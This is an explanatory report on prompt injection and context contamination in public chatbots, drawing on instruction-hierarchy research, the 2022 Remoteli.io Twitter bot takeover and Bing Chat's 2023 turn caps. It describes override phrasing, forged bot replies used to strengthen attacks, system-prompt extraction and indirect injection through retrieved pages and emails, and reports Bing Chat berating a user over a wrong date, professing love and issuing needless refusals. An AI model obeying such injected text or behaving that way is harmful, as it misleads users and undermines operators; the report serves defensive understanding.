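# Prompt injection and context contamination in public chatbots, and the use of short memories and response limits as defences

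## How a public bot assembles what the model reads

A public chatbot answers messages from anyone. Examples include a shop's help window, a library's enquiry service, and a social network account that replies when people mention it. Many now run on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that writes its reply as a continuation of the text it receives. The organisation that runs the bot, its operator, gives the model instructions about what the bot is for. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" for visitors' messages that displace those instructions, after another developer, Riley Goodside, had published examples. Earlier text can also change a bot's behaviour without containing any command, an effect this report calls context contamination. Both depend on how the application assembles the text it gives the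 model.

### A model without memory

A language model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, because the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, has no lasting internal state. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* that the application therefore has to send the earlier turns (each a user message and the bot's reply) again with every request. The visitor sees a continuous conversation, but the model receives a series of separate requests, each with a longer transcript than the one before.

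Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, shows this with a greeting. The first request contains two words but counts as 12 tokens, presumably because the count includes some formatting around the message. Tokens are the units in which models read and write text, and are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The second request repeats the greeting, adds Claude's one-word answer and a new question, and counts as 30 tokens.

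Some services now store the conversation for the developer. OpenAI offers this feature, and Anthropic is testing one. This saves the application some work, but the model still has to process the old text, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in a chain of replies as new input each time.

The context is all the text that the model receives when it writes a reply. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a single request can use, and OpenAI counts the input, the reply and any intermediate reasoning towards it. Operators often send the model far less than the window allows, and what they send is the effective context. Even ChatGPT cuts very long conversations, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave. It gives priority to the newest and most relevant text, and the user may not know what was removed. Operators can cut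 old text in several ways, which have different side effects.

### One request, part by part

In an invented example, a visitor has already asked a town library's help bot two questions and now sends a third. The application searches the library's website for a relevant page, places it before the new message and sends the model the following. The token counts are also invented but realistic.

| Part of the context | Content | Writer | Tokens |
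|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Opening hours, loan rules, and an instruction to answer only questions about the library, in plain language | Library staff | 210 |
| First turn | A question about Sunday opening, and the answer | Visitor and model | 45 |
| Second turn | A question about renewing a book online, and the steps | Visitor and model | 80 |
| Retrieved page | The events page, with public comments underneath | Staff and commenters | 620 |
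| New message | A question about booking for Saturday's story hour | Visitor | 18 |
| Total | | | 973 |

The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, makes up just over a fifth of this input. The visitor's new message makes up under 2%. Nearly two thirds comes from a web page where strangers can add comments.

Because the application resends the conversation, the model reads earlier messages again at every request. If turns average 80 tokens and retrieved pages are excluded, the twentieth request carries the system prompt, nineteen earlier turns and the new message, for a total of 210 + 19 × 80 + 18 = 1,748 tokens. All twenty requests come to 19,760 tokens, of which 360 are the visitor's new messages. A sentence that the visitor typed in the second message has by then gone to the model nineteen times. If that sentence pulls the bot off course, it does so again at every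 request until the application drops it.

The model receives the material listed in the table as one continuous stream of tokens, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes it, with instructions, questions, old replies and retrieved pages one after another. In 2022 developers built such prompts by joining strings of text, and Willison compared the resulting weakness to SQL injection, in which a website visitor types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's data through separate channels. Willison at first hoped for a similar remedy for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the way these models work.

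### Role labels and how far they hold

The application labels each message with a role, and the service turns these labels into tokens in the same stream as the text. The *Model Spec* lists five roles: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for the business building the application, user for the people who write to it, assistant for the model's earlier replies, and tool for the output of programs such as a web search. The library's instructions would count as a developer message under this scheme, while Anthropic has operators put theirs in a field called "system". Operators commonly call the instructions the system prompt in both cases.

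The labels carry an order of authority called the instruction hierarchy, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2024. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) ranks them, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool, and gives the example of a mathematics tutor. The developer tells the model to help without giving away the answer. When the pupil asks for just the answer, the model should offer a first step instead.

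*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule exactly. The rule starts with the set of all possible replies and narrows it one role at a time, from the highest role to the lowest. If some of the remaining replies follow a role's instructions, only those replies stay in the set. If none do, that role's instructions are ignored and the set stays as it was. At the library, a visitor who asks for the answer in Spanish gets it, because some replies are both about the library and in Spanish. A visitor who asks for a school essay on volcanoes does not get one, because no such essay satisfies the system prompt.

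A cruder rule, that the model refuses every instruction from an untrusted source, would also turn away the Spanish speaker. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Willison highlighted the original proposal's point that some instructions in untrusted text are harmless and that refusing them all can make the product worse. Software also can't separate instructions from data in advance. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes an email that is information in one conversation, while the same email in another amounts to a directive to share project details outside the company.

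So the model has to apply the hierarchy itself, which it does because of its training. No separate mechanism stops a low-ranking sentence from influencing the reply. To see what the labels do inside several models, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages in different role labels, trained a simple classifier to detect the label from the model's internal activity, and then applied it to text whose style and label disagreed. The classifier's readings followed the style, so text that sounded like a user's registered as a user's even under a tool label. In 1,000 attempts to make a model with access to files leak them, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), which reviews recent studies of the question, also concludes that roles and labels can be confused.

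*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested how often the training works, using 2,323 conflicts between instructions and 32 model configurations. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user over instructions hidden in tool output in 69.6%. Models differed widely on the hidden instructions: Claude Opus 4.6 followed the user in every case, and Qwen 3 235B in 5.4%. When users conflicted with the system prompt, models were most likely to follow its rules about permitted subjects and opinions, at 93.8%, which is somewhat reassuring for an operator like the library. When the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override its rule, average compliance on a shared set of tests rose from 78.3% to 93.2%.

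All three researchers work for HiddenLayer, a security company with an interest in the problem, though their figures for the best models hardly exaggerate it. A more serious limitation is that the tests used a single user message built from templates. People who adjust their attempts as they go do better. Guo and colleagues, at OpenAI, gave GPT-5-Mini additional training in the hierarchy, and its average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adjusted their attempts, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the retrained model still followed the lower-ranking instruction in nearly one in eight of those cases. It also scored slightly lower than before on general chat quality and on users' preferences.

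OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that this kind of gap persists because no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use, and because a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A model is therefore likely to obey the operator, and a good model is very likely to, but the operator can't treat obedience as guaranteed.

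### Injection, jailbreak and contamination

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction, against the operator's wishes. If a visitor tells the library bot to forget about books and answer everything in rhyme, and it does, that is a direct injection, because the user wrote it. If someone leaves the same demand in a comment under the events page, and the bot follows it after the application retrieves that page for a visitor asking about story hour, the injection is indirect. That visitor has done nothing wrong and may never learn why the answer rhymed. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) defines indirect injection as malicious input from an external source, typically the output of a tool, that makes the model act in ways neither the user nor the designers intended.

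A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model give answers that its safety training is meant to prevent. It targets limits set by the company that trained the model and may not involve the library's rules. For example, a visitor might ask how to get into a neighbour's library account, be refused, and then ask again, saying it is for a scene in a novel. Some jailbreaks pass off the user's text as the operator's, so they are also injections. Ye and colleagues note that jailbreaking is the broader category in ordinary chat.

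Context contamination is a lasting change in a bot's behaviour caused by earlier text in its context, whether or not that text contained a command. For example, a visitor might mention to a library's bot that the library shuts at four on Fridays, when it actually shuts at six. Eight messages later the same visitor asks when to return a book on Friday, and the bot says before four. A rule about whose commands the bot should follow does little to prevent this, because nobody gave a command.

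Giovanny and colleagues tested something close to this in 15-turn conversations with three models. They established a fact in the first four turns and introduced a contradictory falsehood in the fifth. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted the falsehood. GLM-4.5-Air repeated or built on it in 23.2% of the turns from the fifth onwards, and Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite in 37.9%. Gemini's rate depended heavily on how the falsehood was presented. It was 23.5% when the user merely cited a source for the claim and 94.0% when the text ordered the model to accept it. In about a quarter of the affected Gemini conversations, the model had not returned to the truth by the end. The study covers only ten facts and three small models, most of its authors are independent researchers, and another language model did the scoring, so the exact rates deserve less weight than the differences between models.

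The same instruction can cause both direct injection and contamination. If a visitor tells the library bot to sign every reply "Captain Dewey" and the bot complies, that is a direct injection. Ten turns later, the application has dropped the visitor's message to save space, but the model keeps signing as Captain Dewey because the transcript still contains its earlier signed replies, which is contamination. The *Model Spec* gives the model's own earlier messages no authority, but they still influence its next reply. OpenAI and Anthropic also let applications submit "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, and some websites accept forged histories containing such messages from the visitor's browser.

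### What is different about a public bot

Everything so far also applies to a private assistant. A public bot is harder to defend, first because its users are anonymous and can try as often as they like. Suppose a bot follows its operator in 99 of 100 hostile attempts, which is better than most of the averages above. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%, and in 500 attempts it would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from each refusal and copy what worked for others, so the real odds are probably worse for the operator.

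People also have a reason to inject prompts into a public bot, because a screenshot of a company's bot saying something absurd is worth sharing, whereas an injected joke on a private assistant amuses only one person. When a recruitment startup released an automatic Twitter bot in September 2022, Willison saw "a furious wave of prompt injection exploits".

On social networks, a bot often answers one participant in a thread while its context includes messages from all the others. Role labels help little here, because they rank the operator above the users but don't rank one user above another. The *Model Spec* resolves conflicts at the same level in favour of the later message. This is sensible when one person changes their mind, but in a thread of strangers it means that whoever writes last can override what somebody else asked for.

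Training alone leaves this gap, so operators add defences outside the model. They can use an input filter, a program or second model that checks each message before the bot answers and rejects suspect ones, though it sometimes rejects a harmless message (a false positive). They can shorten the context by passing on only part of the stored conversation, or by clearing it after a fixed number of turns (a turn cap), so that hostile text reaches the model fewer times. They can also limit how often, at what length or on what subjects the bot replies, so that a manipulated bot can do less damage.

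## The remoteli.io Twitter bot, taken over by single messages in 2022

On 15 September 2022, Twitter users took over a bot that the job site Remoteli.io ran to promote remote work. Each takeover needed only one tweet. The technique had reached a wide audience three days earlier.

### From a translation prompt to a Twitter bot

On 12 September the data scientist Riley Goodside posted a demonstration on Twitter using GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He instructed the model to translate a text from English into French, but the text contained an instruction to disregard that and produce a taunt, and GPT-3 produced the taunt. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model, which it must not follow. GPT-3 still produced the taunt, as Willison recorded in the post where he named the attack. Willison treated it as a security flaw in any product built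 this way, and showed that a similar message could make the model print the operator's instructions.

Others had already found the flaw. In a comment on a post by the security writer Schneier (2022), Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI safety startup, claimed that he had discovered it on 3 May and privately disclosed it the same day. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) also credits Preamble, whose researchers published a paper on the problem shortly before the takeover.

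The Remoteli.io bot ran on GPT-3. According to Ars Technica, it normally answered tweets directed at it with general statements about the benefits of remote work. Willison says it answered any tweet that mentioned remote work, and that the company released it on 15 September. That date is doubtful, because AI Weirdness' *Ignore all previous instructions* says the bot usually kept to its cheerful message, which suggests it had been running for a while.

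By early afternoon Pacific time, the bot was "getting absolutely hammered", as Willison put it in an exchange preserved by Parecki (2022). Users got it to write a haiku about pigeons, draw pictures with text characters and accuse a US senator of being a serial killer. It also claimed responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which gave Gizmodo the headline for *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot to Claim Responsibility*. The Decoder noted that some of the replies broke Twitter's rules and should have got the account banned.

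One user asked the bot for its original instructions. The bot's reply, reproduced by The Decoder, described its task as answering "the tweet" in favour of remote work and writing as "we". Hundreds of people joined in, and the bot shut down late that day. Ars Technica did not report who switched it off.

### How a tweet became an instruction

Neither Ars Technica nor The Decoder had an account from Remoteli.io of how the bot worked. The disclosed instruction, together with Willison's description of such bots to Ars Technica, gives the likely mechanism:

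1. The program stored a fixed instruction to answer the tweet cheerfully about remote work, speaking as "we".
2. When a suitable tweet appeared, the program pasted its words after the instruction.
3. The program sent the combined text to GPT-3, which wrote a likely continuation.
4. The program posted that continuation from the company's account.

Suppose somebody tweets that remote work gets lonely on Fridays. The combined text contains a task and some material for it, so the likely continuation is an upbeat reply about remote work. Now suppose somebody tweets about remote work but adds an instruction to disregard everything before it and write a haiku about pigeons. The combined text now contains two instructions. The second comes later, is more specific and explicitly cancels the first, so a haiku is a likely continuation. Nothing has malfunctioned, because the program was built to paste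 in tweets and GPT-3 was built to continue text.

The bot's replies suggest that the company's instruction kept some influence even during a takeover. When a user demanded a threat against the president, the bot answered "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". The "we" and the enthusiasm for remote work came from the company, and the threat came from the user. AI Weirdness reproduced this with an invented bot that recommended a brand of glue for every problem. When told to drop its instructions and review a film, the bot still worked the glue into its review. Both instructions were part of the text given to GPT-3, which had no step for accepting one author's authority and rejecting the other's, so both affected its output.

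### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named the attack after SQL injection, which follows the same pattern. A website's program builds a database command by joining pieces of text, such as an instruction to find a user and the name a visitor typed. A visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, followed by their own command. The database then runs that command, which can delete a whole table of users.

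Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name, and sends the name separately. The database has already parsed the command, so it treats whatever is in the name as a name, even if it looks like a command. Programmers don't have to guess what an attacker will type.

Willison (2022) noted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that OpenAI already had a GPT-3 model for editing text that took its instruction and its input in separate fields, but that injections in the input still worked on it. Separate fields help a database because its software has rules for treating their contents differently, whereas a language model turns both into text to continue. Willison also quoted a programmer known as Glyph, who argued that SQL injection exploits a mistake in how a program writes its command, which can be fixed by correcting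 the syntax, but a prompt has no formal syntax to correct.

Without such a rule, developers have to anticipate what people will write. Willison argued that a defence that worked 99% of the time would fail as soon as somebody found the remaining 1%, and that anyone able to write a sentence could look for it. Developers would also have to retest their defences whenever they changed models. He also doubted that using a second model to detect attacks would work, because attackers could try to manipulate that one too.

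In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, went further and called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many security professionals assume the two are alike, and so may choose the wrong defences. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because a language model only predicts the next token, whereas a database handles instructions and data differently.

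David C proposed thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can normally fix such a program, but he argues that they can't fix a language model the same way and should limit what it can do. He recommends a rule from a discussion involving Willison that when a model reads text from someone, its powers should drop to that person's.

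The rule works well for an email assistant, which can read a stranger's message without being able to forward the owner's files. It is harder to apply to a bot like Remoteli.io's, whose only known power was to publish replies in the company's name. A stranger lacks that power, but the bot could not do its job without it. Willison told Ars Technica that an injection probably doesn't matter much if only the person who wrote it sees the result, but anyone on Twitter could see this bot's replies.

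### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers have mainly responded by training models to give some sources priority over others. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), who proposed the instruction hierarchy, blamed injection on models that gave a stranger's text the same priority as the operator's. They created two kinds of training examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed these at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

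In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the training improved protection of the system prompt by 63%. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training examples included no jailbreaks. However, the model started to refuse or ignore some harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues advised developers to put the task in the system message and outside text in a separate user message. If both are pasted into one prompt, as apparently happened with the Remoteli.io bot, the model has no label to distinguish the task from the outside text.

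In 2026, Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that wrote hostile messages, tested them on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised them based on the results. Simple programs graded the answers, for instance by checking for a forbidden word. Some requests only looked forbidden, and the model lost marks for refusing them. When the researchers left out those requests, average resistance to hostile instructions rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. A model can easily become harder to manipulate by becoming less useful, so a resistance score means little unless the model is also tested on harmless requests.

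The retrained model scored 100% on OpenAI's fixed set of injections hidden in tool output, up from 44%, but human testers still succeeded against it in nearly one task in eight. That rate fell to 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked each reply. The researchers had recruited 127 testers and offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type, to be split among those who succeeded.

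The success rates per attempt are closer to what a public bot faces. The testers succeeded in 1.5% of attempts against the original model, 0.4% against the retrained one and 0.2% when the second copy checked the replies. At those rates, if 300 people each sent the bot one independent attempt, the chance of at least one success would be 99%, 70% and 45%. The comparison is rough, because paid testers who refined their messages were probably more skilful than most pranksters, and the tasks were simple rules rather than a company's whole brief. It still suggests that training would have made attacks on the Remoteli.io bot succeed much less often, but would not have reliably prevented an embarrassing reply.

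Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished model. The attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing, though more slowly when the second copy checked the replies. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, a trained model can overlook an instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or reason correctly about them and still give an answer that breaks the rule.

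Warnings like the one Goodside tried now help many models, but some far more than others. McCauley and colleagues measured how often models resisted instructions hidden in tool output. Average resistance rose from 63.4% with no warning in the system prompt to 76.2% with a detailed one. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5%. When users directly tried to override the system prompt, models with public weights, which an operator can run on its own machines, followed it in 78.6% of conflicts on average, compared with 88.7% for closed models. An operator therefore needs to test the particular model it plans to use, with its own instructions.

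### Whether developers expect a complete solution

Two weeks after David C's article, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) took a similar view of the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, which reads web pages and acts on them for the user. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained a model to search for attacks and used the ones it found to train the agent. In one attack, the user asked only for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI expects this cycle to make attacks rarer and more expensive, but says the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult.

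Anthropic took a similar position when it presented results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent. It called a 1% attack success rate a meaningful risk and said that no browser agent was immune.

Newer results are much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These results make it harder to argue that training can achieve only modest protection, but they don't establish immunity. If each of the 129 scenarios counted as one independent trial, finding no successful attacks would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The browser tests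 also concern instructions hidden in web pages, while the people who took over the Remoteli.io bot wrote to it directly.

### Why a short memory gave no protection

Each recorded takeover of the Remoteli.io bot took a single tweet. The instruction the bot disclosed also refers to "the tweet", in the singular, so each reply probably drew on only one tweet. It remains unclear whether the program ever included earlier tweets from a thread. Outsiders were guessing even at the time. When Parecki asked what the bot was supposed to say, Willison replied that he wasn't sure.

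If the inference is right, the bot already had almost the shortest memory possible. This didn't help, because the hostile text was in the one message it had to read to answer. A turn cap like the one Microsoft gave Bing Chat in 2023 would have had no earlier messages to clear. Even if the program did include earlier tweets, dropping them would have left the hostile one in place.

Some of the tweets also included an invented reply in which the bot had already obeyed. When AI Weirdness tried this on its glue bot, the bot criticised the glue it was supposed to recommend. AI Weirdness suggested that including such an example makes a takeover more likely to work. Shortening a bot's memory to drop earlier turns can't remove the invented exchange, because it is part of the new message.

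A one-tweet memory would have kept one user's takeover from affecting the reply to the next person, so each prankster would have had to start again. This was easy because the tweets that had worked were public, and people could copy and adapt them without knowing any programming. Limiting the bot's memory could not prevent that. Willison thought copying was the main reason so many of the hostile tweets began identically.

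## Bing Chat's cap on conversation length in 2023

Users could take over the Remoteli.io bot with one tweet. Bing Chat, which Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, by contrast became notorious for replies it gave late in long conversations. Microsoft responded by capping conversation length.

### Hostile replies and declarations of love

Microsoft opened a preview of Bing Chat to people on a waiting list. The bot ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that the public could not yet use, and could search the web before it answered. According to *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of the product's safeguards, the application sent the model the user's new message, the recent conversation, Microsoft's standing instructions and the top search results for each reply. The context had the same parts as the library bot's, except that the retrieved text could come from anywhere on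 the web.

*Bing* (Willison, 2023) collects some of the strangest replies from Bing Chat's first days. In one conversation, a Reddit user asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Bing Chat answered that the film, due in December 2022, had not come out yet, even though the bot correctly gave the current date as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, the bot insisted that the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, complained that the user was wasting its time, and finally told the user to admit the mistake, stop arguing or start a new conversation "with a better attitude".

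Two days later Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, talked to the bot for two hours. The Irish Times reprinted his account as *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023). The bot politely refused to reveal its instructions. Roose then asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality, and it wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. After about an hour it gave its name as Sydney, its internal code name, and told Roose that it loved him and that he did not love his wife. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice with links, then went back to asking for his love.

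A Washington Post reporter had a similar but milder experience. According to Fortune (2023), the bot said it felt "betrayed and angry" when the reporter revealed, after several questions, that they were a journalist.

### Microsoft's two explanations

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the preview's first week, acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the bot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft gave two reasons for this.

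One problem was that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, since by the fifteenth question its context could still hold the previous fourteen. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* adds that the model sometimes mixed up the user's questions, the search results and its own replies. This resembles the role confusion that Ye and colleagues later measured in other models.

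The other reason was that the model tended to match the tone people used with it. A language model is likely to continue a quarrelsome transcript with another quarrelsome reply. Microsoft said that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it.

The idea that the bot mirrored the user's tone explains Roose's conversation better than the one about *Avatar*. Roose admitted deliberately pushing the bot towards dark subjects. The *Avatar* user stayed fairly polite and even professed good intentions, but the bot became harsher. Its hostility more plausibly came from its own earlier replies, which were still in the context. One irritable reply could make another more likely, whatever the user wrote. This is context contamination rather than prompt injection, since nobody had told the bot to be rude.

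Willison suspected that the problem lay in how Microsoft had prepared the bot. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human judgements of its answers, and he guessed that Microsoft had instead relied mainly on written instructions, which asked for replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". If he was right, long conversations exposed this weakness, and shortening them would only hide it. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that he did not know why the bot had declared its love, but that the length and range of the conversation might have contributed.

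### The three parts of the cap

On 17 February, Microsoft announced in another post headed *The new Bing & Edge* that it was limiting users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, users had to clear the context by clicking a broom icon beside the search box.

Under the five-turn limit, the transcript contained at most four earlier turns when the model wrote its fifth reply, so there was little text that could make it increasingly confused or hostile. A user trying to provoke the bot gradually had four replies to work with, whereas Roose had talked to it for about an hour before it declared its love for him.

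Clearing the context removed the earlier messages. If the limit had only interrupted the conversation, the model would have received the next question with the same history. Changing the subject was not enough. When Roose asked for a rake, the bot answered the new question, but the earlier messages were still in its context and it soon returned to the earlier subject.

The limit of 50 turns a day allowed ten full sessions, so it restricted how many fresh attempts one person could make without shortening any conversation. Users had to sign in with a Microsoft account, which made such a limit easier to enforce. Microsoft's announcement gave no separate reason for the daily limit. gHacks suggested that heavy load on the service might have been one reason the company was slow to raise it.

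At first, users could not easily tell when a session was about to end. While the limit was six turns, Microsoft added a turn counter and coloured stoplights under each reply. A user nearing the last turn could then save a useful answer and restate the important parts in the next session. This took some effort, but it let the user choose what to carry over.

### How the limit rose

Microsoft raised the limit several times over the next fifteen weeks. Comeau (2023), in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*, dates the first increase, to six turns, to Tuesday 21 February. Microsoft executives announced most later increases on Twitter. Trade sites reproduced their dated posts on the increases to eight turns (Neowin, *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*, 2023), ten (Digital Trends, *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat’s restrictive turn limits*, 2023), fifteen (Neowin, 2023)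 and thirty (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

Other accounts differ slightly. *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (Huculak, 2023) dates the fifteen-turn limit to 14 March, a day after the executive's post. It dates the twenty-turn limit to 25 March, but that may be when a test began, because Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) says Microsoft tested the limit before making it permanent. Microsoft's release notes describe a single jump from six turns to ten and leave out the step at eight.

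| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Comeau |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Digital Trends |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | Neowin |
| 25 March (possibly as a test) | 20 | 200 | Huculak |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Windows Central |

The daily limit sometimes moved separately. It had reached 100 on 24 February, while sessions were still limited to six turns.

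By 13 March the cap had reached 15 turns, the length at which Microsoft had said the trouble began, and within two weeks it had risen again. Microsoft must by then have trusted other changes to control the problem, or accepted more of it. One of those changes was a tagging system introduced in late February. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, said it "allows the model to disambiguate between different parts of the context", according to gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023). Tagging dealt directly with the confusion Microsoft had described, without shortening conversations. gHacks took the increase to eight turns as a sign that tagging was working, although Microsoft released no measurements to confirm this.

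By September, Parakhin described the cap as a way to slow down automated users and remind people to start afresh when they changed subject, rather than mainly as a protection against strange replies. Search Engine Roundtable (2023) quotes him as saying that "Nobody hits 30". He added that software could have detected a change of subject, but this would have required another call to the model and made replies slower.

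Microsoft renamed the product Copilot in Bing in November 2023. In February 2024, Microsoft (2024) still listed the turn limit among Copilot's safeguards against "conversational drift", without stating the number of turns.

### What the cap cost users

When Microsoft introduced the cap, it argued that few people would notice. It said that the vast majority found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

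That 1% figure is little help in estimating how many conversations a five-turn cap would cut short, because it leaves out those that ran past five turns but had fewer than 50 messages. Fifty messages make 25 turns if Microsoft counted questions and answers separately, or 50 turns if it counted only questions.

A Microsoft spokesperson gave Comeau a more useful figure, saying that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages. The other tenth or so had 15 or more, which is at least seven and a half turns. The cap would have cut all of these short, along with some sessions of fewer than 15 messages.

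Long conversations account for a larger share of use than of sessions. Suppose, hypothetically, that 90 sessions last three turns each and 10 last twenty. The long sessions make up 10% of sessions but 200 of the 470 turns, or 43%. A five-turn cap would remove 150 turns, nearly a third of all use, while leaving 90% of sessions unaffected. Microsoft and the people who complained could therefore both have been describing the service accurately.

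Some of this lost use was not valuable, because some long sessions were attempts to make the bot misbehave. Comeau admits that he pestered it and encouraged it to break Microsoft's rules. However, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing and Edge*, its post announcing the increase to six turns, that many users wanted longer chats back so that they could search more effectively. It promised to restore them, which suggests that it also saw the original cap as too tight.

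Past use was also a poor guide to the value of long conversations because the preview had been running for only ten days. Most people were presumably using the new search tool as they had used the old one, for quick questions. Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would use the chat for "social entertainment", and said that its internal testing would not typically turn up such long and intricate sessions. Someone who plans a trip or works through a difficult document may need many turns, and each answer can depend on earlier ones. People were unlikely to get used to working this way with a bot that became repetitive after 15 questions. The cap then prevented them from doing so, and usage figures could no longer be used to judge how long people would have liked to continue.

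Parakhin's remark that nobody reached 30 turns is better evidence that the later cap rarely interrupted conversations. But he gave no figures, only his own experience of researching papers. Users had also had months of shorter limits by then, so they may have become used to starting new conversations.

Restrictions other than the cap also annoyed users. Windows Latest (2023) found the bot "very dumbed down" after Microsoft's updates and reported that it could no longer create questionnaires, which would have affected a two-turn conversation as much as a long one. In the update that introduced the turn counter, Microsoft said it had also fixed behaviours that unnecessarily constrained replies or made them seem defensive. The bot also irritated users by sometimes announcing, for no obvious reason, that it could not continue a conversation. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Microsoft later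 cut the worst category of these refusals by more than two-thirds. Complaints from this period therefore can't be used to measure the harm done by the cap alone.

### What the cap could and could not stop

The cap was well suited to problems that developed gradually. Roose's conversation could not have lasted an hour, and the *Avatar* argument would have ended earlier. In the excerpts that Willison published, the bot first complains about wasted time in reply to the user's eighth message. With a limit of five messages, the user would still have received the wrong answer about the film and a suggestion that they were confused about the year, but not the hostile messages that followed.

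Nobody outside Microsoft can say how much the cap reduced hostile replies, because the company published no rates from before and after it. Microsoft did have a way to measure harmful content. Its April 2023 account describes a program that played the user in simulated conversations with the bot. GPT-4 then labelled the results, using guidelines that Microsoft had refined until the labels largely matched those given by people. Counting screenshots would not isolate the cap's effect, because other things changed at the same time. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reports that on the day the cap arrived, the bot also stopped discussing itself, a subject that had led to some of its strangest replies. Later experiments that vary only the length of a conversation show the effect of length more clearly.

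Some emotional replies came too early for the cap to prevent. In another exchange that Willison reproduced, a user asked whether Bing Chat remembered their previous session. It said yes, produced an empty box and began to lament its lost memories. When the user asked how this made it feel, it wrote that it was sad and scared. The exchange took five user messages, so it would have fitted within the original cap if the screenshots show the session from its beginning.

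The cap could not stop an attack in the first message because, as with the Remoteli.io bot, there was no earlier history for a limit to remove. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) reported that, the day after the launch, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu used prompt injection to obtain the bot's instructions. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, obtained what appeared to be the same instructions with a single message.

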